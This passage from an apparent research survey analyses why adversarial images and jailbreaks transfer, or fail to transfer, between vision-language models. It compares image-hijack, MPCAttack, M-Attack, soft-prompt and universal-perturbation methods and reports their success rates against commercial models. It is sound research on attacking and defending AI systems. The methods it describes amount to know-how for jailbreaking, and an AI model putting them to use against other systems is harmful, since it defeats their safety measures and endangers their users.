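Even on the surrogate itself, an image can do well on a text loss without achieving the attacker's goal. Bailey and colleagues optimised images to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. The attack succeeded 92 per cent of the time with a perturbation limit of 16, but only 64 per cent of the time with no limit. They suspect that the images made without a limit caused the model to produce the prepared opening words without answering the request.

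### Whole VLMs with other aims

*Image Hijacks* helps to separate the attack's aim from the type of surrogate, because it tested four aims, only one of which was jailbreaking. With a budget of 16, one image made LLaVA answer 99 per cent of new instructions with the same fixed sentence. Another made it copy the user's text into an email command 90 per cent of the time. A third, meant to make the model answer as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, worked for 10 per cent of the test questions at that budget and 85 per cent with no limit on the changes to the image.

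Bailey and colleagues tested transfer with the fixed sentence. Images computed on either LLaVA or BLIP-2 never worked on the other. They then optimised one image on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together. It succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time on LLaVA and 80.6 per cent on InstructBLIP, but never on BLIP-2, the model from which InstructBLIP was developed. In informal tests, the Eiffel Tower images did not transfer either.

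Safety training can't explain these failures, because repeating a harmless sentence doesn't require a model to break its rules. They are therefore evidence against the idea that images computed on whole VLMs fail to transfer only because jailbreaking is hard. However, the test was demanding, because the model had to produce the exact sentence. The jointly optimised image lowered the loss on BLIP-2 from about 5 to between 3 and 4. If this is an average per token, as is usual, the typical probability of a correct token rose from about 0.7 per cent to between 2 and 5 per cent, which is still far too low to produce a whole sentence. Bailey and colleagues hoped that more surrogates would help, but the jailbreak images that Schaeffer and colleagues later optimised on groups of eight did not transfer either.

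The same method had little effect on a commercial model. *Red Teaming GPT-4V* (2024) used it to compute jailbreak images on MiniGPT-4. The images scored almost 100 per cent on that model by the looser of two criteria, and between 4 and 8 per cent on GPT-4V.

Bailey and colleagues describe an earlier attempt, by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, to hide an instruction in an image by bringing the image's embedding close to that of the written instruction. The embeddings never got close enough to affect the model's behaviour much, and Bailey and colleagues had the same result when they tried the method informally. The obstacle is the modality gap, which is the tendency of encoders to place images and texts in separate regions of the embedding space even when their meanings match. An attacker who wants a model to follow hidden instructions therefore has a reason to use a whole VLM, while one who wants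 the model to misdescribe an image can use encoders alone, which need less compute. This probably helps explain why papers with different aims so often use different surrogates.

### MPCAttack: a small VLM among the encoders

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, combine three CLIP encoders with DINOv2 and a small open VLM, InternVL3-1B. They argue that models trained in different ways capture different aspects of an image, so an attack that must work on all of them should depend less on any one model's peculiarities.

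MPCAttack, a method from Li, Xu and colleagues, uses InternVL3 in two ways. First, InternVL3 captions the source and target images. CLIP's text encoder turns the captions into embeddings, which are mixed with CLIP's image embeddings, with the captions given a weight of 0.4. Second, at each optimisation step, MPCAttack takes a vector for the altered image from each of InternVL3, CLIP and DINOv2. Li, Xu and colleagues call the part of InternVL3 that supplies its vector an image encoder, but they don't specify the layer. The loss doesn't use the text InternVL3 would generate about the altered image, so MPCAttack is an embedding attack that includes a VLM, and its results provide little evidence about end-to-end surrogates.

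MPCAttack scales each vector to length 1 and joins them into one long vector. Let a be the cosine similarity between the joined vectors of the altered image and the target, and b the similarity between those of the altered image and the source. The loss is

−log [ exp(ωa/τ) / ( exp(a/τ) + exp(b/τ) ) ],

with τ = 0.2 and ω = 2. Minimising it moves the image towards the target and away from the source, whereas M-Attack's loss ignores the source. (The paper prints ω as a divisor. With ω = 2, that version would stop pulling the image towards the target once a equalled b. Raising ω from 0.5 to 2 increased success on one open model from 37 to 91 per cent, which fits multiplication better.)

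Joining the vectors changes less than one might expect. Because each part has length 1, the similarity of two joined vectors is simply the average of the separate similarities. For three parts,

a = (a₁ + a₂ + a₃) / 3.

M-Attack also averages over its surrogates. Li, Xu and colleagues say their method balances the models adaptively, but this formula gives every model's similarity the same weight at every step. The more substantial changes are the captions, the wider choice of surrogates and the push away from the source.

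On 1,000 images, with a perturbation budget of 16 and a similarity threshold of 0.5, MPCAttack succeeded on 78 per cent of images against GPT-4o, 88 per cent against GPT-5 and 79 per cent against Gemini 2.0. M-Attack's rates against the same models were 58, 68 and 49 per cent. Both attacks mostly failed against Claude 3.5, where MPCAttack succeeded on 8 per cent and M-Attack on 4 per cent.

#### What the added models contribute

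Removing CLIP, DINOv2 or InternVL3 from MPCAttack lowered its success rate, and removing CLIP lowered it most. Replacing InternVL3-1B with the 2-billion-parameter version strengthened the attack, while replacing CLIP with SigLIP 2 weakened it. Li, Xu and colleagues also gave M-Attack the two extra surrogates without changing its loss, which shows how much the surrogates contribute by themselves. The table gives success rates in per cent.

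| Victim model | M-Attack | M-Attack with InternVL3-1B and DINOv2 | MPCAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters) | 17.3 | 24.2 | 32.5 |
| InternVL3 (8 billion) | 68.1 | 79.7 | 88.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion) | 59.9 | 69.6 | 73.9 |
| GLM-4.1V (9 billion) | 31.0 | 33.0 | 58.2 |

MPCAttack beats M-Attack by an average of 19 points. About 8 of those points come from the added surrogates, and the rest come from other parts of the method. On GLM-4.1V, the lead is 27 points, but the surrogates account for only 2 of them.

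Wang, Ma and colleagues added the same two models to M-Attack and tested it on six open VLMs. The success rate rose by 8 to 11 points on five of them and by 23 points, from 43 to 66 per cent, on InternVL3-78B. That model is from the same family as the added VLM, which suggests that the resemblance helps the attack. But M-Attack had also done worst on that model, which left the most room for improvement, and the success rate rose least on InternVL3.5-14B, a newer member of the family.

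The extra models need not make an attack slow. In the same study, MPCAttack was about 20 seconds per image faster than M-Attack.

### M-Attack-V2 with more surrogates

Zhao, Li and colleagues added InternVL3-1B and DINOv2 to the four CLIP encoders of M-Attack-V2 and left every other setting unchanged. They also ran M-Attack-V2 with MPCAttack's surrogates, which include only three CLIP encoders. The table shows success rates in per cent on 100 image pairs, at the lenient threshold of 0.3.

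| Victim model | MPCAttack | M-Attack-V2, four CLIP encoders | M-Attack-V2, four CLIP encoders and the two added models | M-Attack-V2, MPCAttack's surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 48 | 60 | 73 | 74 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38 | 61 | 75 | 62 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 49 | 76 | 83 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98 | 97 | 99 | 98 |
| Grok 4.7 | 100 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100 | 95 | 99 | 99 |

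Success rates on Claude, Grok and Gemini were already too high to improve much. On the three GPT models, the two additions raised success by 7 to 14 points. But with identical surrogates, M-Attack-V2 beat MPCAttack by 24 to 32 points on the same GPT models, so how an attack uses its surrogates mattered more than the additions did.

The gain from the additions may also be smaller than it looks. In a separate test of step sizes, M-Attack-V2 with its four CLIP encoders scored 69 per cent on both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol at the step size used in the main test. The larger set scored only 4 and 6 points higher than that, which is within the margin of error for 100 pairs.

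We also cannot credit any gain to the VLM alone, because DINOv2 was added at the same time. Some older results suggest that DINOv2 contributes little. When Zhao, Li and colleagues were choosing surrogates, they replaced CLIP ViT-B/16 with the base version of DINOv2, and success fell slightly, from 99 to 97 per cent on GPT-4o, from 67 to 65 on Claude 3.7 and from 97 to 93 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But DINOv2 replaced another encoder in that test, and it could still help when added alongside the existing ones. Running M-Attack-V2 with only InternVL3-1B added, and then with only DINOv2 added, would show how much each contributes.

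An encoder doesn't become a better surrogate just because it belongs to a VLM. BLIP-2's vision encoder did poorly in the ten-encoder comparison, so Zhao, Li and colleagues left it out of their attack. BLIP-2's developers kept that encoder frozen, so training with the language model didn't change it. The encoders of VLMs like InternVL3 are trained jointly with the language model, which might make them better surrogates, but none of these experiments compares the same encoder before and after joint training.

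### Holding the aim fixed

An experimenter could isolate the effect of the surrogate by attacking one open VLM in two ways with the same pairs of images. One attack would match the target image's embedding on the VLM's vision encoder. The other would raise the probability that the whole VLM gives the altered image the same description it gives the target image. If both attacks used the same perturbation budget, crops and number of steps, any difference in how often other models described the altered image as the target would come from the choice of loss.

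The studies above all change something besides the type of surrogate. The test on Bard came fairly close to a clean comparison, but only the attack through whole VLMs had to produce a particular sentence. There is some evidence that whole VLMs can work as surrogates for misleading a model about an image. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, the study of shopping agents, reports success rates on GPT-4o of roughly 13 to 16 per cent with one open VLM as the surrogate and roughly 41 per cent with two.

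## Why jailbreak images may fail to transfer: perturbing inputs and perturbing representations

In the 2024 search, jailbreak images failed to transfer even between VLMs with the same encoder, although text jailbreaks often transfer between language models and altered images often transfer between classifiers. Gupta and colleagues, including Schaeffer, attribute the difference to what the attack changes. A change to the input, such as extra words in a prompt, can transfer because every model receives the same input. A change to a model's representation (the vectors it computes from the input) fails on other models unless their representations are geometrically aligned, meaning that the same vector has roughly the same effect in each. Gupta and colleagues argue that an altered image acts on a VLM like a change to its representation, even though the attacker only edits pixels.

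### Two networks that compute the same function

The mathematical argument starts with a network that turns an input x into a vector φ(x) with H entries and takes a weighted sum of them:

f(x) = w·φ(x).

Another network gives the same output for every input but uses different internal vectors. Let Q be any invertible matrix, meaning that a matrix Q⁻¹ undoes its effect. The new network has

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw,

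so its output is

w̃·φ̃(x) = wᵀQQ⁻¹φ(x) = w·φ(x) = f(x).

This holds for every input, including an altered input x + δ, so an input attack has the same effect on both networks, whatever Q is.

A representation attack adds δ to the internal vector instead. The original network's output rises by w·δ, and the new network's rises by

w̃·δ = (Qᵀw)·δ = w·(Qδ).

The attack transfers in full only if w·(Qδ) = w·δ. This holds for every δ only if wᵀQ = wᵀ, which is false for most matrices Q.

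For example, suppose φ(x) has two entries and the original network outputs the first. The new network stores the same two numbers in the opposite order and outputs the second. Any change to the input changes both networks' outputs by the same amount. But adding 1 to the first entry of the internal vector raises the original network's output by 1 and does not change the new network's output.

How much of an attack usually survives? Gupta and colleagues let Q be a random rotation, possibly with a reflection. For a given length of δ, the strongest attack on the original network points along w. The transfer ratio R is the effect on the new network divided by the effect on the original:

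R = w·(Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and its rotated copy Qw. Since Qw points in a random direction, R behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the H coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/H, and a typical coordinate has a size of around 1/√H. More exactly, the average size of R is

E|R| ≈ √(2/(πH)),

and the chance that it reaches some threshold t is limited by

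P(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2).

For H = 1,024, the average size of R is √(2/(1,024π)) ≈ 0.025, so the attack typically keeps about 2.5 per cent of its strength. The chance that |R| exceeds 0.1 is at most 2 exp(−5.115) ≈ 1.2 per cent, but this bound is loose and the true figure is nearer 0.14 per cent. R is negative half the time, and the attack then pushes the new network's output the wrong way.

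Only the chance of a large ratio falls exponentially with the number of dimensions, although the paper says this of the harm itself. The average ratio falls much more slowly. At 4,096 dimensions, the vector width in the language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that Gupta and colleagues tested, it is still half as large as at 1,024.

### Classifiers and soft prompts

To test the prediction on real networks, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 image classifiers from different random seeds. All reached about 95 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They then took 20 images of one class and looked for a single perturbation that would move them all to another chosen class. Pixel perturbations worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the other networks as on the attacked ones. Perturbations added at an internal layer worked on the attacked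 networks but rarely on others. Those at the first layer sometimes transferred, perhaps because separately trained networks still differ little there. A larger perturbation budget made the internal attacks stronger on the attacked networks but did not help them transfer.

The pixel budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1. If colour values ran from 0 to 1, the smallest budget was about four times the usual 16/255, and the largest would let an attacker replace the whole picture. Some attacks might have transferred because the altered images actually showed the new class. That would not explain why the internal perturbations failed to transfer, and their failure is good evidence that networks trained on the same task can use their internal vectors differently.

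For language models, the internal attack was a soft prompt, a series of vectors that enter the model directly and need not correspond to words. Gupta and colleagues optimised 80 such vectors to make a model comply with AdvBench requests, then tested them on other models whose vectors have the same width. They attacked each of eight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families five times. The soft prompts' strength on the attacked model varied a lot between runs, but they had almost no effect on other models.

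Soft prompts also give the attacker more freedom than text does. Eighty vectors of width 4,096 contain 327,680 adjustable numbers, while a typical GCG suffix has 20 tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues had suspected that excessive freedom stops images from transferring, and the same could be true of soft prompts.

Soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on three datasets and saved four checkpoints from each run, which gave 13 models including the original. Many soft prompts worked as well on the other 12 models as on the one attacked. The average cosine similarity between two of these models' vectors for the same text was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

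This fits the theory, but fine-tuned copies also compute nearly the same function, so we can't tell from the test how much of the transfer comes from aligned vectors and how much from similar behaviour.

Gupta and colleagues also measured centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange a set of inputs relative to one another. It was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned copies and ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for independent models. Models can score 0.99 even when soft prompts don't transfer between them because, as Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, linear CKA doesn't change if either set of vectors is rotated. Two networks that differ only by a random rotation would score 1, but soft prompts would still fail between them. Cosine similarity is therefore the relevant measure here. The formula that Gupta and colleagues print also omits the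 centring step, and this omission can inflate scores when all of a model's vectors share a large component.

### Text suffixes and noise added after the projector

The next tests used 16 VLMs from the Prismatic suite, built on Gemma, Mistral and Llama language models. Gupta and colleagues optimised text suffixes on two VLMs at a time, using 25 harmful requests, and tried them on the other 14 without any image. The success rate of a single suffix could range from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the model attacked. Transfer seemed stronger between VLMs with related language models. Sharing a vision encoder made little or no difference, which is unsurprising because there was no image to encode.

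These results show that the VLMs share weaknesses that text can exploit. To find out why images don't exploit them, the researchers compared the vectors that different VLMs compute for 100 CIFAR-10 pictures. After the projector, no pair of VLMs had similar vectors by cosine similarity, although some groups had high CKA. By the last layer of the language model, VLMs built on the same language model had very similar vectors again.

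Gupta and colleagues also extracted the patch vectors before the projector, but they report similarities only for the two later stages, so the comparison lacks the measurement that would best isolate the projector's effect. If VLMs share a frozen encoder, any difference in their vectors after the projector must come from the projector, but if their encoders differ, the vectors may have been just as dissimilar before it.

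In the last experiment, Gupta and colleagues optimised noise on the projector's output vectors for an image, using only the language model that follows. This time the jailbreaks transferred. The team concludes that projectors change the vectors enough to stop image attacks from transferring, while the language models are similar enough to share a weakness.

Taken literally, the theory predicts the opposite result, because noise added after the projector is a representation attack by the paper's own definition, and the VLMs' vectors at that point were not aligned. According to the abstract, transfer occurs when VLMs are sufficiently aligned after the projector, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that no pair was sufficiently aligned there. Soft prompts enter a language model at the same place, and they failed to transfer between independent models. The results would be consistent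 if the successful transfers were between VLMs built on the same language model or on closely related ones. Like the fine-tuned copies of Llama 3, these language models would respond similarly to the same added vectors even if their projectors differed.

### The step from representations to images

An attacker who uploads a picture can change its pixels but can't add noise after the projector, and each VLM computes its own vectors from those pixels. In the mathematical argument, changing pixels is an input attack, which transfers perfectly. Treating it as a representation attack is an interpretation based on the projector findings, and Gupta and colleagues present it partly as an analogy. They suggest that from a VLM's "perspective", text is the data and an image is more like an implant acting on a brain.

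A later version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, states the mechanism more firmly. Text enters every model through a shared, discrete tokeniser (the program that divides text into tokens), while each model maps images through its own projector. An altered image therefore produces orthogonal vectors (vectors at right angles) in different models, which prevents transfer.

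But the paper's own algebra shows that orthogonal vectors are not enough to prevent transfer. If a pixel change shifts the original network's internal vector by u, it shifts the other network's vector by Q⁻¹u. When Q is a random rotation in 1,024 dimensions, these two shifts are almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity that is typically only about 0.025. Yet both outputs change by w·u, because the other network undoes the rotation when it computes its output.

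The same applies to real VLMs. Someone could rotate a projector's output at random and build the reverse rotation into the language model's input. The vectors passed between the two parts would be completely different, but the VLM would give the same answers, and every jailbreak image would still work. Gupta and colleagues suggest that randomly rearranging a model's weights might disrupt representation attacks. If the rearrangement leaves the model's answers unchanged, it would stop soft prompts copied from another model but not jailbreak images.

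If a jailbreak image works on only one of two VLMs, the models compute functions that differ on at least that image. They may still agree about ordinary photographs, because training rewards both for describing those correctly. The difference could well arise in the projector, if jailbreak images give it vectors unlike those of any ordinary picture. Under this explanation, jailbreaks fail to transfer because the models treat unusual inputs differently, and differently oriented vectors would not prevent transfer by themselves.

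Swapping projectors between Schaeffer and colleagues' one-stage and two-stage models would help test this. If jailbreak images made on the one-stage model worked on the two-stage model once that model had the one-stage projector, the projector would be the main obstacle to transfer. The researchers would have to check that the modified model could still describe ordinary pictures.

### Image attacks that get through the projector

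Attacks that match encoder embeddings are evidence against the simple form of the claim, because their images also go through the victim's projector and often succeed. Nie and colleagues' O-Attack matches the target at several late layers of three CLIP encoders. It succeeded on 77 per cent of images against GPT-5.4, 82 per cent against Claude 4.6 and 81 per cent against Gemini 3.1. With the same surrogates, M-Attack succeeded on 29, 43 and 38 per cent. Those commercial models may not have projectors, but M-Attack and FOA-Attack also transfer to open VLMs that do.

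An attacker can make a change in one part of a model's processing and measure the loss in another. Inkawhich (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, changed the pixels of images but measured the loss on a classifier's internal features. This beat competition-winning methods by more than 30 per cent on measures of targeted success. Using a model's representations to guide an attack can therefore improve transfer, even if perturbing them directly usually does not.

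| Attack | Change made to | Loss measured on | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, O-Attack | pixels | encoder embeddings | often |
| Jailbreak images of 2024 | pixels | text output | almost never |
| UltraBreak | pixels, with constraints | meaning of text output | partial |
| Text suffixes | text | text output | from never to always |
| Soft prompts | vectors entering the language model | text output | almost never, except on near-copies |
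| Noise after the projector | vectors entering the language model | text output | yes, between some VLMs |

The three pixel attacks have very different success rates, so where the change is made can't fully explain why jailbreak images fail to transfer. UltraBreak is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that projectors block these images, because it transferred to VLMs from unrelated families using a single surrogate.

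In *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) report that images they computed through a projector transferred to other VLMs, including Gemini and GPT models. Their surrogate was the Q-Former, a projector that uses 32 learned queries to extract information from the encoder's output. They used a version that its developers had trained on image-text pairs but not yet connected to a language model. They matched the 32 outputs to a target text and raised the probability that the Q-Former's own text component would write that text. The attack did better than methods that use encoders alone.

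An adversarial image can transfer even when the gradient used to make it passed through a projector. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the projector not yet being tuned to any particular language model, which fits Gupta and colleagues' account that a projector and language model become specific to each other. Cao and colleagues' attack is not directly comparable to jailbreak images, however, because it aimed to make models misdescribe images and its loss also included a term for the encoder's embeddings.

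Projectors may also have more in common than their vectors suggest. Li, Yang and colleagues, in *On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, agree that projectors differ substantially between VLMs, but they trained a general substitute projector for attacks without access to any victim model. They report that it improved the transfer of an attack meant to cause any wrong description, and it would be unlikely to help against many VLMs if their projectors had nothing in common.

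### Text jailbreaks also depend on similarity

Shared input alone doesn't explain why text jailbreaks transfer better between some language models than others. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 20 open models with 33 jailbreak strategies applied to 313 harmful requests. They measured similarity by checking whether two models place the same harmless prompts close together. Among the most similar pairs, a jailbreak's strength on one model was always a good predictor of its success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer.

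Angell and colleagues then trained models to imitate models from other families, using only the imitated models' replies to harmless requests. The representations became more similar, and jailbreaks transferred better to the imitated models. These results make the distinction between input and representation attacks less clear, but they don't contradict the algebra, because real language models don't compute the same function. The similarity measure also ignores rotation, so it can't show whether the models' vectors point the same way. Imitation makes two models' answers more alike as well as their representations, and either change could explain the better transfer.

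Transfer also depends on the type of jailbreak. According to *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, a later version of the same study, prompts that ask a model to adopt a persona transfer far more often than prompts written in cipher. The paper attributes this to natural language drawing on what models have in common, while ciphers exploit quirks of particular models. Similarly, image changes that depict a bus may transfer better than patterns that resemble nothing.

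### What Gupta and colleagues leave open

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a random rotation, that the unstable soft prompts limit their conclusions, and that their similarity measures are rough and may not capture what matters for transfer. They describe alignment as one condition that allows representation attacks to transfer and say there may be others. They also note that earlier image attacks which transferred had different aims from theirs. Some put meaningful content in the picture, some only made the output more toxic, and some sought one particular response, whereas a universal jailbreak must work for many requests. They don't know which of these differences explains why the earlier attacks transferred.

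They did not test early-fusion models, but they suggest that jailbreak images failed to transfer between Chameleon models because those models also represent images differently. But if both sizes of Chameleon use the same fixed list of image tokens, their images enter through a shared, discrete tokeniser, as text does, and should count as input data. Rando and colleagues' negative result would then be evidence against the explanation, but only weak evidence, because the larger model refused almost everything.

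Gupta and colleagues also did not measure how model size affects alignment. They suggest that even representation attacks might transfer widely if models' representations converge as the models grow, as some researchers argue.

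## Whether vision encoders converge, and whether that explains transfer across sizes

If large and small encoders arranged images in the same way, an attacker could use a small one to predict how a large one would respond. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are moving towards this kind of agreement by converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained with different objectives and on different data or types of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory in which people see only shadows of the real world. In this analogy, photographs and captions are both shadows, and a network that learns enough from either should recover the same underlying structure.

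### Agreement measured by nearest neighbours

Two encoders' vectors can differ in width, and the order of their entries is arbitrary, so comparing them entry by entry would be pointless. Huh and colleagues instead compare which images each encoder places close together. For each of n images, they list the k nearest other images according to encoder f, do the same for encoder g, and measure how much the lists overlap:

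m(f, g) = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_f(i) ∩ N_g(i)| / k.

Here N_f(i) is the list of neighbours of image i under f. The score is 1 if the two lists match for every image. Two unrelated encoders would score k/(n − 1) on average, or about 0.01 with the 10 neighbours and 1,000 photographs that Huh and colleagues used.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models, measuring each model's ability by how many of 19 image classification tasks it solved. The more tasks a group of models solved, the more its members agreed on which images were most similar. However, only 17 of the models were vision transformers. Another 49 were ResNet-18s, small convolutional networks that differed mainly in their training images, some of which were synthetic. The weaker models may have disagreed because they were trained on very different images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ability, let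 alone size.

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence: fewer representations work for a model that must solve many tasks, a larger model is more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions, more strongly in larger models. The second reason makes attacks built on small encoders harder to explain, because it implies that large encoders resemble each other most, so a large surrogate should work better than a small one against a large victim. But bigger encoders had no general advantage in the comparisons of surrogates described earlier.

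The convergence was also far from complete. Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models, but the alignment score reached only 0.16. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

### Objections and retests

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity measures rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. One of these is CKA, which compares the overall arrangement of the models' representations. If two models assigned n images independent random vectors of width d, the usual CKA score would be about d/(n + d). With 1,024 images and vectors of width 1,024, the score would be about 0.5. Neighbour overlap doesn't have this problem, because its chance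 level depends only on n and the number of neighbours, k.

Depth causes a second distortion, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer one gives 768 scores, and the highest will be above a typical score even if all of them are due to chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairing of the data many times, recomputing the reported score each time, and counting only similarity above the shuffled results. After this correction, the trend towards global similarity largely disappeared. The models still had similar sets of neighbours for each item, but not similar distances to those neighbours.

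This may have been an overcorrection. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove the global trend, so they consider the question open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that relations between images persist locally and globally after correction, but that agreement weakens as the measure requires closer matches in distance.

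Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, raised a different objection. Among only 1,024 pictures, two models may produce the same nearest neighbour because the collection contains no closer match. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million and still counted 10 neighbours, the overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. It stayed stable only when they enlarged the neighbourhood in proportion, to 1 per cent of the collection, or 150,000 neighbours at that scale. The two models' representations evidently match on broad categories and little else.

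For attacks on vision encoders, though, the important comparison is between two image models, and their agreement held up much better. In the same test, pairs of models that process the same kind of data, such as DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found a maximum of 0.54 between vision models and 0.14 between a vision model and a language model, using the smaller collection. The best match never involved the models' final layers, although most attacks match embeddings from those layers.

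Gupta and colleagues suspect that successful language models all learn roughly the same internal representations, while the vision encoders in VLMs each develop their own. Herbst and colleagues found about as much overlap between vision models as between language models, so neighbour scores don't show this contrast. However, Gupta and colleagues used stricter measures and applied them to the vectors after the projector.

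### From shared neighbours to shared weaknesses

Convergence would explain transfer in the ideal case, where a single rotation turned the small encoder's embedding of every image into the large encoder's. Rotation preserves angles, so any gain in similarity to the target on the small encoder would be an equal gain on the large one, however much the encoders differ in size.

Some evidence suggests that real models differ by something close to a rotation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) assigns each word the internal vector that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately maps one model's word vectors onto another's, even between vision and language models. In one test, the researchers rotated a word's vector from a text-only language model and added it to the patch vectors inside a VLM. The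 VLM then reported a different object, but only in the part of the image where they had added the vector. An attacker without access to the model's internals could not do this, but the experiment shows that the shared structure can affect a model's description of an image.

The weak point is the phrase "for every image", because convergence studies test ordinary photographs, not adversarial images. In a world where every natural picture has two pixels of equal brightness, an encoder that outputs the first pixel and another that outputs the second would agree perfectly on every natural picture, giving a neighbour score of 1. An attacker who raises only the first pixel changes only the first encoder's output. If the attacker raises both pixels equally, the attack transfers completely, because natural pictures also vary in this way.

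Real photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow, and training on them does little to determine how an encoder responds to changes that don't occur in photographs. Two encoders can therefore represent photographs similarly and still be vulnerable to different adversarial changes.

CLIP and DINOv2 seem to be an example. They share a good part of their neighbours even among millions of photographs. Yet in the ten-encoder comparison by Zhao, Li and colleagues, images altered on OpenAI's ViT-L/14 reached a similarity of only 0.10 to 0.13 with their targets on the DINOv2 encoders. The two studies used different versions of these encoders and different measures, so the contrast is suggestive at best. In a much smaller test on 15 pairs of images, *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) measured how far the same alterations moved the patch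 vectors of five encoders. CLIP and DINOv2 again responded differently, with an average cosine distance of about 0.05 for CLIP ViT-B/32 and between 0.13 and 0.18 for DINOv2. The paper attributes the small shift in ViT-B/32 to its coarse patch grid.

*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that depends on this gap. It compares a suspect encoder's output with those of several trusted encoders and treats disagreement as a sign of manipulation. They designed it mainly for backdoors, where someone has tampered with one encoder so that it gives a wrong output for any image containing a trigger. The trusted encoders still give correct outputs for such an image. An altered image that transfers well is harder to catch, because it can move the trusted encoders' outputs towards the same wrong answer.

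### One perturbation for many models

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, looked for a single pattern δ that misleads many encoders when added to almost any photograph. In the untargeted version, the attacker minimises the average of

cos( f(x + δ), f(x) )

over many photographs x and many CLIP encoders f, with a budget of 12. The targeted version moves the photographs towards a chosen text instead.

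Computing gradients on dozens of encoders at every step would be slow, so X-Transfer chooses a few from a pool of 16, 32 or 64. It gives each encoder i the score

Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ),

and uses those with the highest scores. Rᵢ is a running average of the attacker's loss on that encoder, which is high if the pattern doesn't yet fool it. The second term favours encoders that the attack has rarely used, where nᵢ is the number of times it has chosen encoder i and n is the total number of choices. After 1,000 choices, an encoder chosen 10 times gets a bonus of 1.18, and one chosen 100 times gets 0.37. Huang and colleagues say this selection rule is not the main reason for the attack's success.

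The X-Transfer pattern transferred to VLMs and to CLIP encoders outside the surrogate pool, and larger pools improved transfer. Even the smallest pool contained four types of network, two convolutional and two transformer, so the shared weakness isn't specific to one architecture. But all the surrogates were CLIP models or close variants, and many open VLMs contain CLIP encoders. A larger pool is also more likely to include a model closely related to the one attacked. X-Transfer is therefore good evidence that CLIP models share a weakness, but much weaker evidence that vision encoders in general converge.

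UnivIntruder reaches further beyond CLIP. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, computed universal patterns on a single CLIP model and tested them on 85 image models, including ordinary classifiers with no connection to CLIP. The attacker needs the names of the victim's classes but not its training data. For a photograph x with label t₀ and a target class t, the attack compares two differences:

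f(x + δ) − f(x) and g(t) − g(t₀),

where f is CLIP's image encoder and g its text encoder. It makes the first point in the direction of the second, and away from the corresponding differences for the other classes. The subtraction removes much of what was specific to the original photograph, which is useful because the attacker's photographs may look nothing like the victim's. Random changes of scale, rotation and position keep the pattern from fitting the surrogate too closely.

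The attack's highest success rates were 99 per cent on models trained on CIFAR-10, 85 per cent on ImageNet models, and 80 per cent on commercial VLMs, including Claude 3.5. A typical victim may be considerably harder to fool than these best cases, but the results are still difficult to explain if transfer requires a victim derived from CLIP.

However, they don't require the victims to share CLIP's internal geometry. A universal pattern has to produce the target class on photographs of many different things, so it can't depend much on what any one photograph shows and must itself supply the evidence for the target. If it supplies features that really distinguish the target class, any competent classifier might respond to them.

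### Which features and layers carry over

Encoders may share some features but not others. VCP-Attack (2026) is a targeted attack built on eight large CLIP-type encoders. Its paper compares those encoders using principal component analysis, which ranks the directions in an encoder's embedding space by how much the embeddings vary along them. On 1,000 reference images, the encoders' top ten directions had an average overlap of 0.60, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). The average was 0.12 for the ten directions with the least variation and 0.01 for ten random directions.

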